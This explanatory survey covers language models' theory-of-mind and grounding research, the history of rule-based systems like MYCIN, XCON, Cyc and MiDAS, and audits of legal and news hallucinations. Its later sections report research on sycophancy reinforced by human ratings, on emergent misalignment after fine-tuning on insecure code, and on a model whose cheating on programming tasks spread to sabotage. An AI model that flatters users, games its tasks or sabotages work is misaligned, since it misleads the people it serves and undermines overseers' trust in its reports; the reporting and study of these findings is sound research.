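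Largely the same heads did this for a photograph taken before an object moved, and for Python code in which one variable keeps an old copy of a list. Adding the signal from photograph stories to belief stories changed the answers at least as much as adding the signal from belief stories did. The models therefore seem to use a general method for detecting outdated records, rather than memorized stories or a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other processes handle beliefs specifically.

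### Knowing a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they infer about a person's knowledge. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models have to say whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The table includes results from a later version of the paper.

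| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently makes the same mistake. It calls Mary's purchase unreasonable because the chips are moldy, although she can't know that. Three models stayed at or below 30% when the researchers reworded the question, which suggests that they weren't just taking "reasonable" to mean "advisable, given the facts". The behavior question doesn't have this ambiguity. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy varied much less between the three questions.

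Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about a character's awareness raised its score to 96.9% on behavior and 84.1% on judgment. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less. In one story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o wrote at length about the neighbor's safety and predicted that he would call animal control, without accounting for the fact that he didn't know about the snake.

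Help can also improve a model's accuracy on one type of question while reducing it on another. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) showed the small model Llama 3.1 8B a solved example from a similar story. Its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 66.0% on behavior questions but fell from 26.2% to 14.0% on judgment questions.

Newer models still have the gap. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of a table with colored blocks. A partition hides one block from a person on the far side, who asks for a block to be moved, such as the largest one. The models had to name the right block without first reasoning in writing. In 71% of cases they correctly said which blocks the person could see, but they chose the right block in only 12%, usually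 picking the one the person couldn't see.

Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and GPT-5.5 in none. When the prompt first asked what the person could see, GPT-5.5 got ten right, while GPT-5.4 still got none. Adults make this mistake too. In published studies, the gap between their answers to the two kinds of question was about 44 percentage points, compared with 59 for the models. Twelve scenes are too few for fine comparisons, but Gemini's perfect score is evidence that not all such models fail this way.

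Models do better when the task mentions beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models move objects and direct characters between rooms until each character held a specified belief. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting. The same model predicted Mary's behavior correctly only 64% of the time. The supermarket story never mentions beliefs, so the model has to infer that they matter.

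More reasoning does not reliably improve a model's social understanding. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than non-reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse with more reasoning effort.

### Asking, confirming and repairing

People can ask each other questions instead of inferring everything. Common ground is what people in a conversation know and assume together, and know that they share. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, describes two people cleaning adjacent rooms. Bob plugs in the vacuum cleaner and leaves to answer the phone. Steve sees it idle and takes it away. Each acts sensibly on what he knows, and one question would have prevented the problem. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification,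 and Detection* (2026) notes that people readily take silence for agreement, so they can think they share common ground when they have misunderstood each other.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three ways of building common ground: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what someone said. They took real conversations involving a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. In one conversation, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The real teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated her on her responsibilities.

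On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, it never asked what someone meant. An instruction meant to fix this raised its rate of follow-up questions to 42%, above the human supporters' 28%, but it often asked them at different points than the supporters did.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared two versions of the open model Mistral and concluded that training on people's preferences erodes these habits. The figures for emotional support are more mixed. After the training, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but acknowledged what people said more often. Its timing was slightly less like the human supporters' on all three acts.

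In 2025 Shaikh and colleagues studied logs of real conversations with assistants. The models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and 16 times less likely to ask a follow-up question, and early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns. The same year, Shirley Wu and colleagues introduced CollabLLM, a training method that simulates how a conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply for the eventual result. A clarifying question can then score better than an immediate answer. In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This suggests that models ask few questions at least partly because training rewards replies one at a time.

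### Programs with explicit models of the user

Symbolic AI programs reasoned about users' goals long before chatbots. Around 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault built one that played a clerk at a train station. If a traveler asks when the Montreal train leaves, the program looks for a plan that the question could serve. Boarding a train requires being at the right gate at the right time, so the program infers that the traveler wants to board and gives both the departure time and the gate number.

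This is the kind of unprompted help that the toddler gives his father at the closet door. It worked because the program allowed for only two reasons to come to a station, to board a train or to meet one. In open conversation, the same question could serve many different plans, and someone would have to write them all down.

Teaching programs had the same difficulty. William Clancey's GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and estimated which rules each student knew, but it could not represent a student's ideas that differed from those rules. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's BUGGY did represent wrong ideas, such as always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, which gives 52 − 17 = 45. But its designers had to find and describe each error, and subtraction is a very small part of what people get wrong. Developers of later tutoring programs estimated that each hour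 of teaching took them 200 hours or more to build.

Worden wants AI systems to keep their common ground with a user in symbolic form. He argues that nobody can prove general properties of a neural network, so tests are weak evidence about untested cases. An explicit record would be easier to inspect and correct, but his paper reports no experiments, and the record still has to be filled in somehow. Having a language model fill it in has helped only modestly so far. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, a symbolic record of characters' beliefs raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of stories from 42.5% to 48.8%, while solved examples raised it to 56.4%.

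### Judging by people's norms

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments by people in the United States. It could take context into account. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In the first published tests, human raters agreed with 92.1% of its judgments.

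The public soon found other errors. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy", and rated being a white man as morally preferable to being a black woman. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save 100 others, the answer was yes, but it changed to no when he asked about saving 101. No moral theory draws a line there, so Delphi had apparently learned which judgments people attach to particular wordings, rather than a principle behind those judgments.

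The developers revised Delphi within weeks. By their figures, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.9% on statements about race and from 97.3% to 99.3% on statements about gender. They corrected the kinds of error that users had reported, much as engineers patch a rule-based system. In the version of the research published in 2025, they acknowledged Delphi's limited awareness of other cultures and explored combining its learned judgments with explicit moral principles.

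Etiquette across cultures is a harder test because the right answer depends on the place. In 2024 Abhinav Rao and colleagues wrote roughly 2,600 short stories based on customs in 75 countries and asked models whether each character had behaved acceptably. Even when the question included the relevant custom, the best models scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%. The models adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global South. Missing knowledge can't explain the errors models made when they were given the custom, though models have since become much better at applying written instructions.

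### How ratings reward agreement

A model can understand a person and know the relevant norms but still say what the person wants to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed the human ratings that developers use in post-training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters who compare two equally good answers choose the agreeable one with probability p. The usual method gives that answer an extra reward of:

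extra reward = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Training then raises the reward while penalizing departures from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy under these rules is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(extra reward ÷ β)

If p is 56%, the extra reward is about 0.24. With β at 0.1, a typical value, the odds of agreeing rise about elevenfold, so a model that agreed half the time would now agree 92% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and raters also reward accuracy. Still, developers can produce a flattering model without intending to, as OpenAI did with an update it withdrew in 2025.

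Myra Cheng and colleagues measured the effects on users in a study first released in October 2025. Across 11 models, the answers endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When readers of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering or a more critical answer. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers felt 62% more certain that they were right in the imagined quarrels and 25% more certain in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated the answers higher and were more willing to use the model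 again. The study measured participants' intentions immediately afterward and did not track whether they repaired their relationships.

### Whether models give better support than people

Language models have outperformed people in some tests of this kind of task. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 patients' questions from a public forum and had health professionals compare a physician's answer with ChatGPT's. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the comparisons and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. The physicians were volunteers whose answers were typically about a quarter as long as ChatGPT's, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they treat patients in their own practice.

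If people give higher marks to advice that leaves them less willing to apologize, as Cheng found, their ratings can't establish that the advice was good for them. This is less of a problem when health professionals rate answers to other people's questions than when users rate advice about themselves. Tests with an answer key avoid it. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with tasks such as judging how someone probably feels or how best to calm them. The models averaged 81% and people 56%, which is good evidence that models can identify what would help. But the test questions are explicitly about feelings, and flattery isn't rewarded.

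### How firmly social training holds

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. None of the examples dealt with ethics or personal advice. The resulting model gave harmful answers to selected questions on other subjects about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions.

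Training on the same flawed code did not produce the broad change when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The change apparently depended on what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

Later work supports this explanation. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and the altered models behaved better when it was weakened. Further training on a few hundred good examples also restored normal conduct. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still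 cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

A bad rule about one drug in MYCIN would have caused bad advice wherever the rule applied, but would not have made the program hostile on other subjects. A language model's good conduct depends partly on a general character it has learned to portray. This lets it behave decently in situations no one wrote a rule for, but also means that a few thousand examples on one narrow subject can change its behavior on many others.

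## Case histories of hand-built systems

Experiments can isolate the cause of a failure, but they seldom show what happens when an organization relies on a system for years. Case histories do show this, but nobody can rerun one with better rules or different managers to find out which mattered more. People also tend to remember the spectacular cases, so a few famous ones are poor evidence of how often hand-built systems failed. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim, such as that a brittle system must be useless.

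### MYCIN's blind trial

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues at Stanford published a test of the treatments MYCIN recommended for ten patients with meningitis. They gave summaries of the same cases to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription without knowing who or what had written it, so each prescriber received 80 ratings.

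| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better, but the test does show that a few hundred rules could match specialists on cases within their field. The judges rejected about a third of MYCIN's prescriptions, but they rejected even more of the specialists', so disagreement among experts probably explains much of this. The judges rated the prescriptions on paper, and nobody measured whether patients would have recovered sooner.

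Every case in the trial was meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered. A cholera patient like the one in McCarthy's example could not have entered the trial, so the result doesn't conflict with his claim that MYCIN was brittle.

MYCIN never went into routine use, mostly for practical reasons. A consultation could take half an hour, because a physician had to type in facts already in the patient's chart. The program needed a large computer that few hospitals had, and it was unclear who would be legally responsible for bad advice. Brittleness also contributed, because MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection, but the program wasn't used enough for anyone to learn how much harm its gaps would have done on a ward.

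### XCON, a brittle system that paid its way

Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers as collections of processors, disk drives, cabinets and cables, and orders often left out something essential. In 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on a program, first called R1 and later XCON, that checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. Unlike MYCIN, which worked backward from a goal, XCON worked forward from the order, applying whichever rule fit the current state of the design. One rule, slightly simplified, assigns a disk drive that has no data channel to a channel that already serves another drive and has room.

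In late 1979 six experts spent an hour or two reviewing each of 50 configurations the program had produced. They found 12 mistakes in its knowledge, which McDermott's group corrected. Digital began using XCON in January 1980. By the mid-1980s the program had processed about 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy. In 1989 Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated that XCON and related programs brought the company more than $40 million a year after costs. This is the company's own estimate, but Digital kept paying for the programs for years, which suggests they were worth having.

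XCON was hard to maintain. It had about 750 rules in 1980 and 6,200 by 1987, when Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that about half the rules changed every year, or roughly 12 changes per working day. The program had 19 million pairs of rules that might affect each other. New products required new rules, and the old rules had become so hard to change safely that Digital reorganized the whole program.

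XCON was as brittle as MYCIN, since it could do nothing with a part nobody had described. But Digital designed the parts, so it knew in advance when the rules would need updating, and it employed people to update them. Technicians usually found mistakes when they tried to assemble the machine, and a wrong cable was cheap to replace. XCON therefore shows that hand-written rules can work at a large scale. It gives little reason to expect the same in everyday life, where no company supplies a list of everything the rules must cover.

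### Cyc's plan to cure brittleness

Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who had taught at Stanford, started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas to write down everyday knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's description of expert systems as brittle and argued that a very large store of general knowledge would fix the problem. When their expertise fails, people fall back on common sense or on analogies with other subjects, and Cyc was meant to do the same.

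The 1985 plan also offered a way around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Suppose Cyc already had a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy army, and had matched drugs with weapons and bacteria with soldiers. Cyc could then suggest a similar rule for medicine and make most of the substitutions itself, and a person would only have to correct the result. As Cyc grew, it would have more material to copy from, so each addition should take less work.

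*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) reports that Cyc's builders planned a ten-year project. They would start with 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia and add whatever a reader needs to know to understand them. They soon concentrated on this background knowledge, which encyclopedias leave out. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then Cyc had about a million such statements, which had taken 100 person-years of work. Lenat expected Cyc to soon gather much of its further knowledge by reading and by learning for itself.

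In 2006 Kathy Panton and colleagues at Cycorp, the company that had taken over the Cyc project, reported that a program translated English sentences into Cyc's logic correctly about half the time. People continued to check each statement by hand. The project eventually reached about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending.

By these totals, the first million statements came at about 10,000 per person-year and the other 29 million at about 15,000, so the effort per statement did not fall nearly as steeply as the 1985 plan predicted. This comparison is rough, because one general rule can replace thousands of specific ones and Cycorp's staff also had other work. The pace picked up after about 2015, perhaps because rules for a particular customer are easier to write down than common sense.

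### How Cyc reasons

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show Cyc's kind of reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer uses six rules:

1. People love their children.
2. If someone you love accomplishes something significant, learning of it makes you happy.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
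4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
6. A daughter is one of a person's children.

In logical form, the first rule is:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

It means that if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 6 and 1 imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this girl. Rule 5 implies that the person knows she is walking, and rule 4 implies that her walking is a significant accomplishment. Rule 2 then implies that the person is happy, and rule 3 implies that they are smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the program can print every step as its explanation.

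Cyc's rules are true only by default, since parents usually love their children but some don't. Cyc at first attached a certainty factor to every statement, as MYCIN did. Lenat dropped these factors because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Builders of other expert systems had resorted to adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place of a certainty factor so that one rule would narrowly override another. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if Fred lives in Vitoria and Cyc has a rule that most people there speak Basque, it concludes that he speaks Basque.

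A chain of such rules becomes less reliable as it gets longer, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. LeCun's calculation about compounding errors in language models therefore applies to Cyc too. So does the reply that errors needn't be independent. In Cyc, a counterargument may also expose an error.

Cyc was also slow. Its logic was rich enough to express sentences about what one country wants another to believe, but a general procedure for reasoning in it took far too long. Lenat's team turned that procedure off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. By 2023 Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 special-purpose procedures, such as one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it quickly and often wrote another procedure. This made Cyc usable, but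 much of its skill then came from the kind of narrow expert knowledge it was supposed to supplement.

Adding true facts could also make an answer worse. Copeland, in *CYC*, examined the builders' solution to the puzzle in which someone loads a gun, waits and fires. Cyc was to prefer the story whose changes had known causes. Its rule that shooting people kills them gave the victim's death a known cause, but it had no known cause for the gun becoming unloaded. Copeland pointed out that this works only while Cyc lacks the fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun. Once it has that fact, both changes have a known cause and the preference disappears. Copeland was criticizing the published design and didn't test the program, but the example is awkward for a project that expected more common sense to make reasoning more reliable.

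### Outside judgments of Cyc

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994 with a list of questions. Stoffer (2000), in *CYC*, quotes one: if Tom is three inches taller than Dick, and Dick is two inches taller than Harry, how much taller is Tom than Harry? Pratt never got to ask his questions, because the demonstrations showed they were far too hard for Cyc. According to Finney (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Cyc contained the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and no link between hunger and starvation. Finney concluded that everything seemed to depend on whether someone had entered the particular fact.

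Pratt said that his expectations had been too high, and Cyc had only about half a million rules at the time. Finney also describes a better result from 1998, when the Pentagon gave teams with a dozen AI systems 300 pages of material to enter and then asked complicated questions about it. Cycorp reported that Cyc outscored all the others combined. The two results are compatible because the teams in the Pentagon's test knew what their systems would need and could enter it, while common sense is useful mainly when nobody could prepare that way.

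Pratt's visit did not produce a proper score for Cyc, and two decades later Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning, explained why it still had none. There was no single task on which to test Cyc. A tester could easily check whether its statements were true, and nearly all of them presumably were, but it was hard to tell how much of common sense was missing because nobody has a list to compare it with. The program was also difficult for outsiders to use, and the last full description of it dated from 1990.

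Davis proposed that outside experts test Cyc on a set of everyday inferences. For each one, they would check whether Cyc contained the necessary knowledge. If it did, they would check whether it could draw the conclusion in a reasonable time, without preferring a wrong answer. If it didn't, they would estimate how much work it would take to add what was missing. He thought four or five experts could do this in several months each, with Cycorp's help. He reported that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", but added that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years.

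MIT Technology Review's *an ai with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes one use of the system. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic typed requests for patients suitable for a study, and the system explained why it had chosen each one. This was useful, but it required new medical knowledge and a new interface, so it can't show how much the system's common sense contributed.

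Lenat died in 2023. In 2025, Liu concluded in *Cyc* that the project had failed and that there was no evidence of general intelligence in the system. That verdict is hard to dispute when the project is measured against Lenat's own goal of a program that would learn by reading. The reason for the failure is less clear. Cyc's builders had put their chance of success at no better than 50% to 60%, and Copeland warned that the project might fail because the task was so difficult, without showing whether its basic assumptions were wrong. Some researchers want to try again. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) maintain in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge is still a goal of AI.

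### A chemistry exam for three knowledge bases

Cycorp did take part in one test with published scores. Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for through his company Vulcan, gave three teams four months to turn 70 pages of an advanced high school chemistry course into logic. The other two teams came from the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. The systems were then given 100 new questions, and chemistry professors marked both the answers and the explanations. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported the results in 2004.

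All three systems did about as well as the median student. The best score was equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, which earns credit at some universities. The systems had to combine what the 70 pages taught to solve new problems, so they did more than look up stored answers.

But the systems did less than a student would. Specialists first translated every question into logic, so the exam didn't test whether the systems could read. Encoding the material cost about $10,000 a page, so a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. Cycorp's system, the only one with a huge store of common sense, did not outscore the other two. Chemistry problems may call for little common sense, so this is only weak evidence against Lenat's main idea. It does suggest that for a well-defined subject, knowledge of that subject matters most, as it did for XCON.

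### Lenat and Marcus's proposal to combine the approaches

Shortly before he died, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, argued that language models and symbolic systems like Cyc could make up for each other's weaknesses. They acknowledged that Cyc often lacked the knowledge it needed, was often too slow, and handled English much worse than ChatGPT. When they questioned ChatGPT, it first answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet* and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

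They proposed five ways to combine the two approaches:

- Cyc could check a language model's statements and help reject false ones.
- Cyc could generate millions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, as training text for language models.
- A language model could translate English into Cyc's logic, which would finally speed up the entry of knowledge.
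- Cyc could work out new consequences of what a user and a model had said in a conversation.
- Cyc could supply step-by-step explanations, with a source for every fact.

The first, third and fourth ideas depend on accurate translation between English and logic. When Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked impressive but had the date, rather than the person, touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that even a garbled translation might give Cyc a useful start. GPT-3 is also a poor guide to what current models can do, since they write long proofs in Lean, which rejects errors of this kind.

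Such proofs are the best evidence for their general idea, because a generative model writes the argument and a symbolic program checks it. But mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, because Lean starts from exact definitions and a proof that passes is correct. Cyc's rules have exceptions, so if Cyc and a language model disagree about whether a parent is smiling, either could be wrong.

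Lenat and Marcus describe a more modest success in medicine. A database linked patients' mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were coincidences. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes, such as a mutation affecting a protein and eventually weakening the bones. These chains often led to further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check against the patients' records. Cyc didn't have to be right every time because these checks could reveal its mistakes.

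### MiDAS and the removal of human review

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse and penalize people without anyone looking at the case. By contrast, physicians would have read MYCIN's advice, and technicians assembled what XCON specified. MiDAS cost about $47 million, and the agency cut roughly a third of its staff as it introduced the system. MiDAS was ordinary rule-based software rather than an AI research project, but it had the weakness that critics had found in expert systems.

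One MiDAS rule spread a worker's income evenly across the quarter. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter, MiDAS divided the $6,000 by 13 and assigned about $462 to every week, including the seven without work. The person then appeared to be hiding income while drawing benefits.

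MiDAS next sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding a new job. People could be found guilty of fraud by default if they didn't answer within ten days or if they ticked the wrong box when asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so $2,000 in benefits could become a debt of $10,000 before interest. The state collected the debt by taking wages and tax refunds.

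The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that MiDAS had made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

Comparing the two error rates partly separates the effect of the rules from the effect of removing people. The rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which suggests that their review prevented many false accusations. But the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. Even with staff involved, the 44% error rate was far too high for accusations of fraud, so having a person somewhere in the process was not enough. Staff who have little time and start from a computer's accusation may simply approve it.

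The income rule was brittle because it failed on anyone who had worked for only part of a quarter. Any caseworker would know that people who claim unemployment benefits have often just lost a job. If the rule had only flagged such cases for a phone call, it would have wasted some staff time. It became a disaster because officials let it trigger penalties. Treating silence as guilt was a policy that officials chose, not a failure of common sense in the software. A clerk who followed that policy would have accused many of the same people.

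Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and under a 2017 settlement it reviewed past cases and repaid about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whose money the state had taken could sue it for damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million. Their case rested on the right to proper notice and a chance to respond before losing property, which even a far more accurate program would have violated if it skipped those steps.

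## Records of generative models in use

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed MiDAS's fraud findings, so anyone can work out how often the software was wrong. Such records are rare for generative models. Most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot don't report it, and many never notice. A reported incident shows that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but incidents can't give a failure rate unless someone has also counted the uses that went well. A thousand reported mistakes would be one in ten over 10,000 uses, but one in a thousand over a million.

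### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It does not include fake citations that no judge noticed.

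The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by that date. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he considers the total small.

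Slow reporting may explain part of the fall. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database had about 712 at the start of 2026. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

The errors are also getting harder to spot. In February 2026 a US appeals court observed that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A clerk can quickly check whether a case exists, but has to read it to check whether the brief quotes and describes it accurately.

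Still, lawyers and litigants have been using AI more, which supports Charlotin's explanation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. That estimate is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If use rose while recorded cases fell, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material has probably fallen too, though its size is unknown.

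The database also can't show which models produced the errors. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers up to October 2026, and only 117 of those entries named a tool. Another 885 US entries involved people representing themselves, who may not know that they need to check citations, or how to.

Tools that look up real cases before answering still hallucinate some of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. These are true rates because the researchers counted every answer, but the tests date from 2024.

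### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC also counted every answer they examined. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose questions their audiences had asked, and told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

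The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of answers from four AI assistants had at least one significant problem. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was sourcing, which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which raised the overall figure considerably. The four assistants were similar in accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

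The assistants sometimes failed to use available information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of them still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The assistants declined to answer only 17 out of 3,113 times, counting additional questions that individual broadcasters chose.

The 45% depends on which questions the study asked, so it isn't an error rate for news questions in general. The share of answers with significant problems other than sourcing ranged from 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Unlike MYCIN's blind trial, the study also had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how much better journalists would have done.

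The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results from the two rounds.

| Answers with a significant problem (BBC only) | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating fact from opinion | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is too large to be chance, but the improvement in accuracy might be chance, since the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

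The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. Those figures are for models that developers have since replaced, while the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year.

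Newer tests used different questions, so they can't replace a repeat of the earlier ones. In August 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) described a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reported that chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment, in ways that lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy. As in the courts, errors that are harder to notice may be replacing plain falsehoods.

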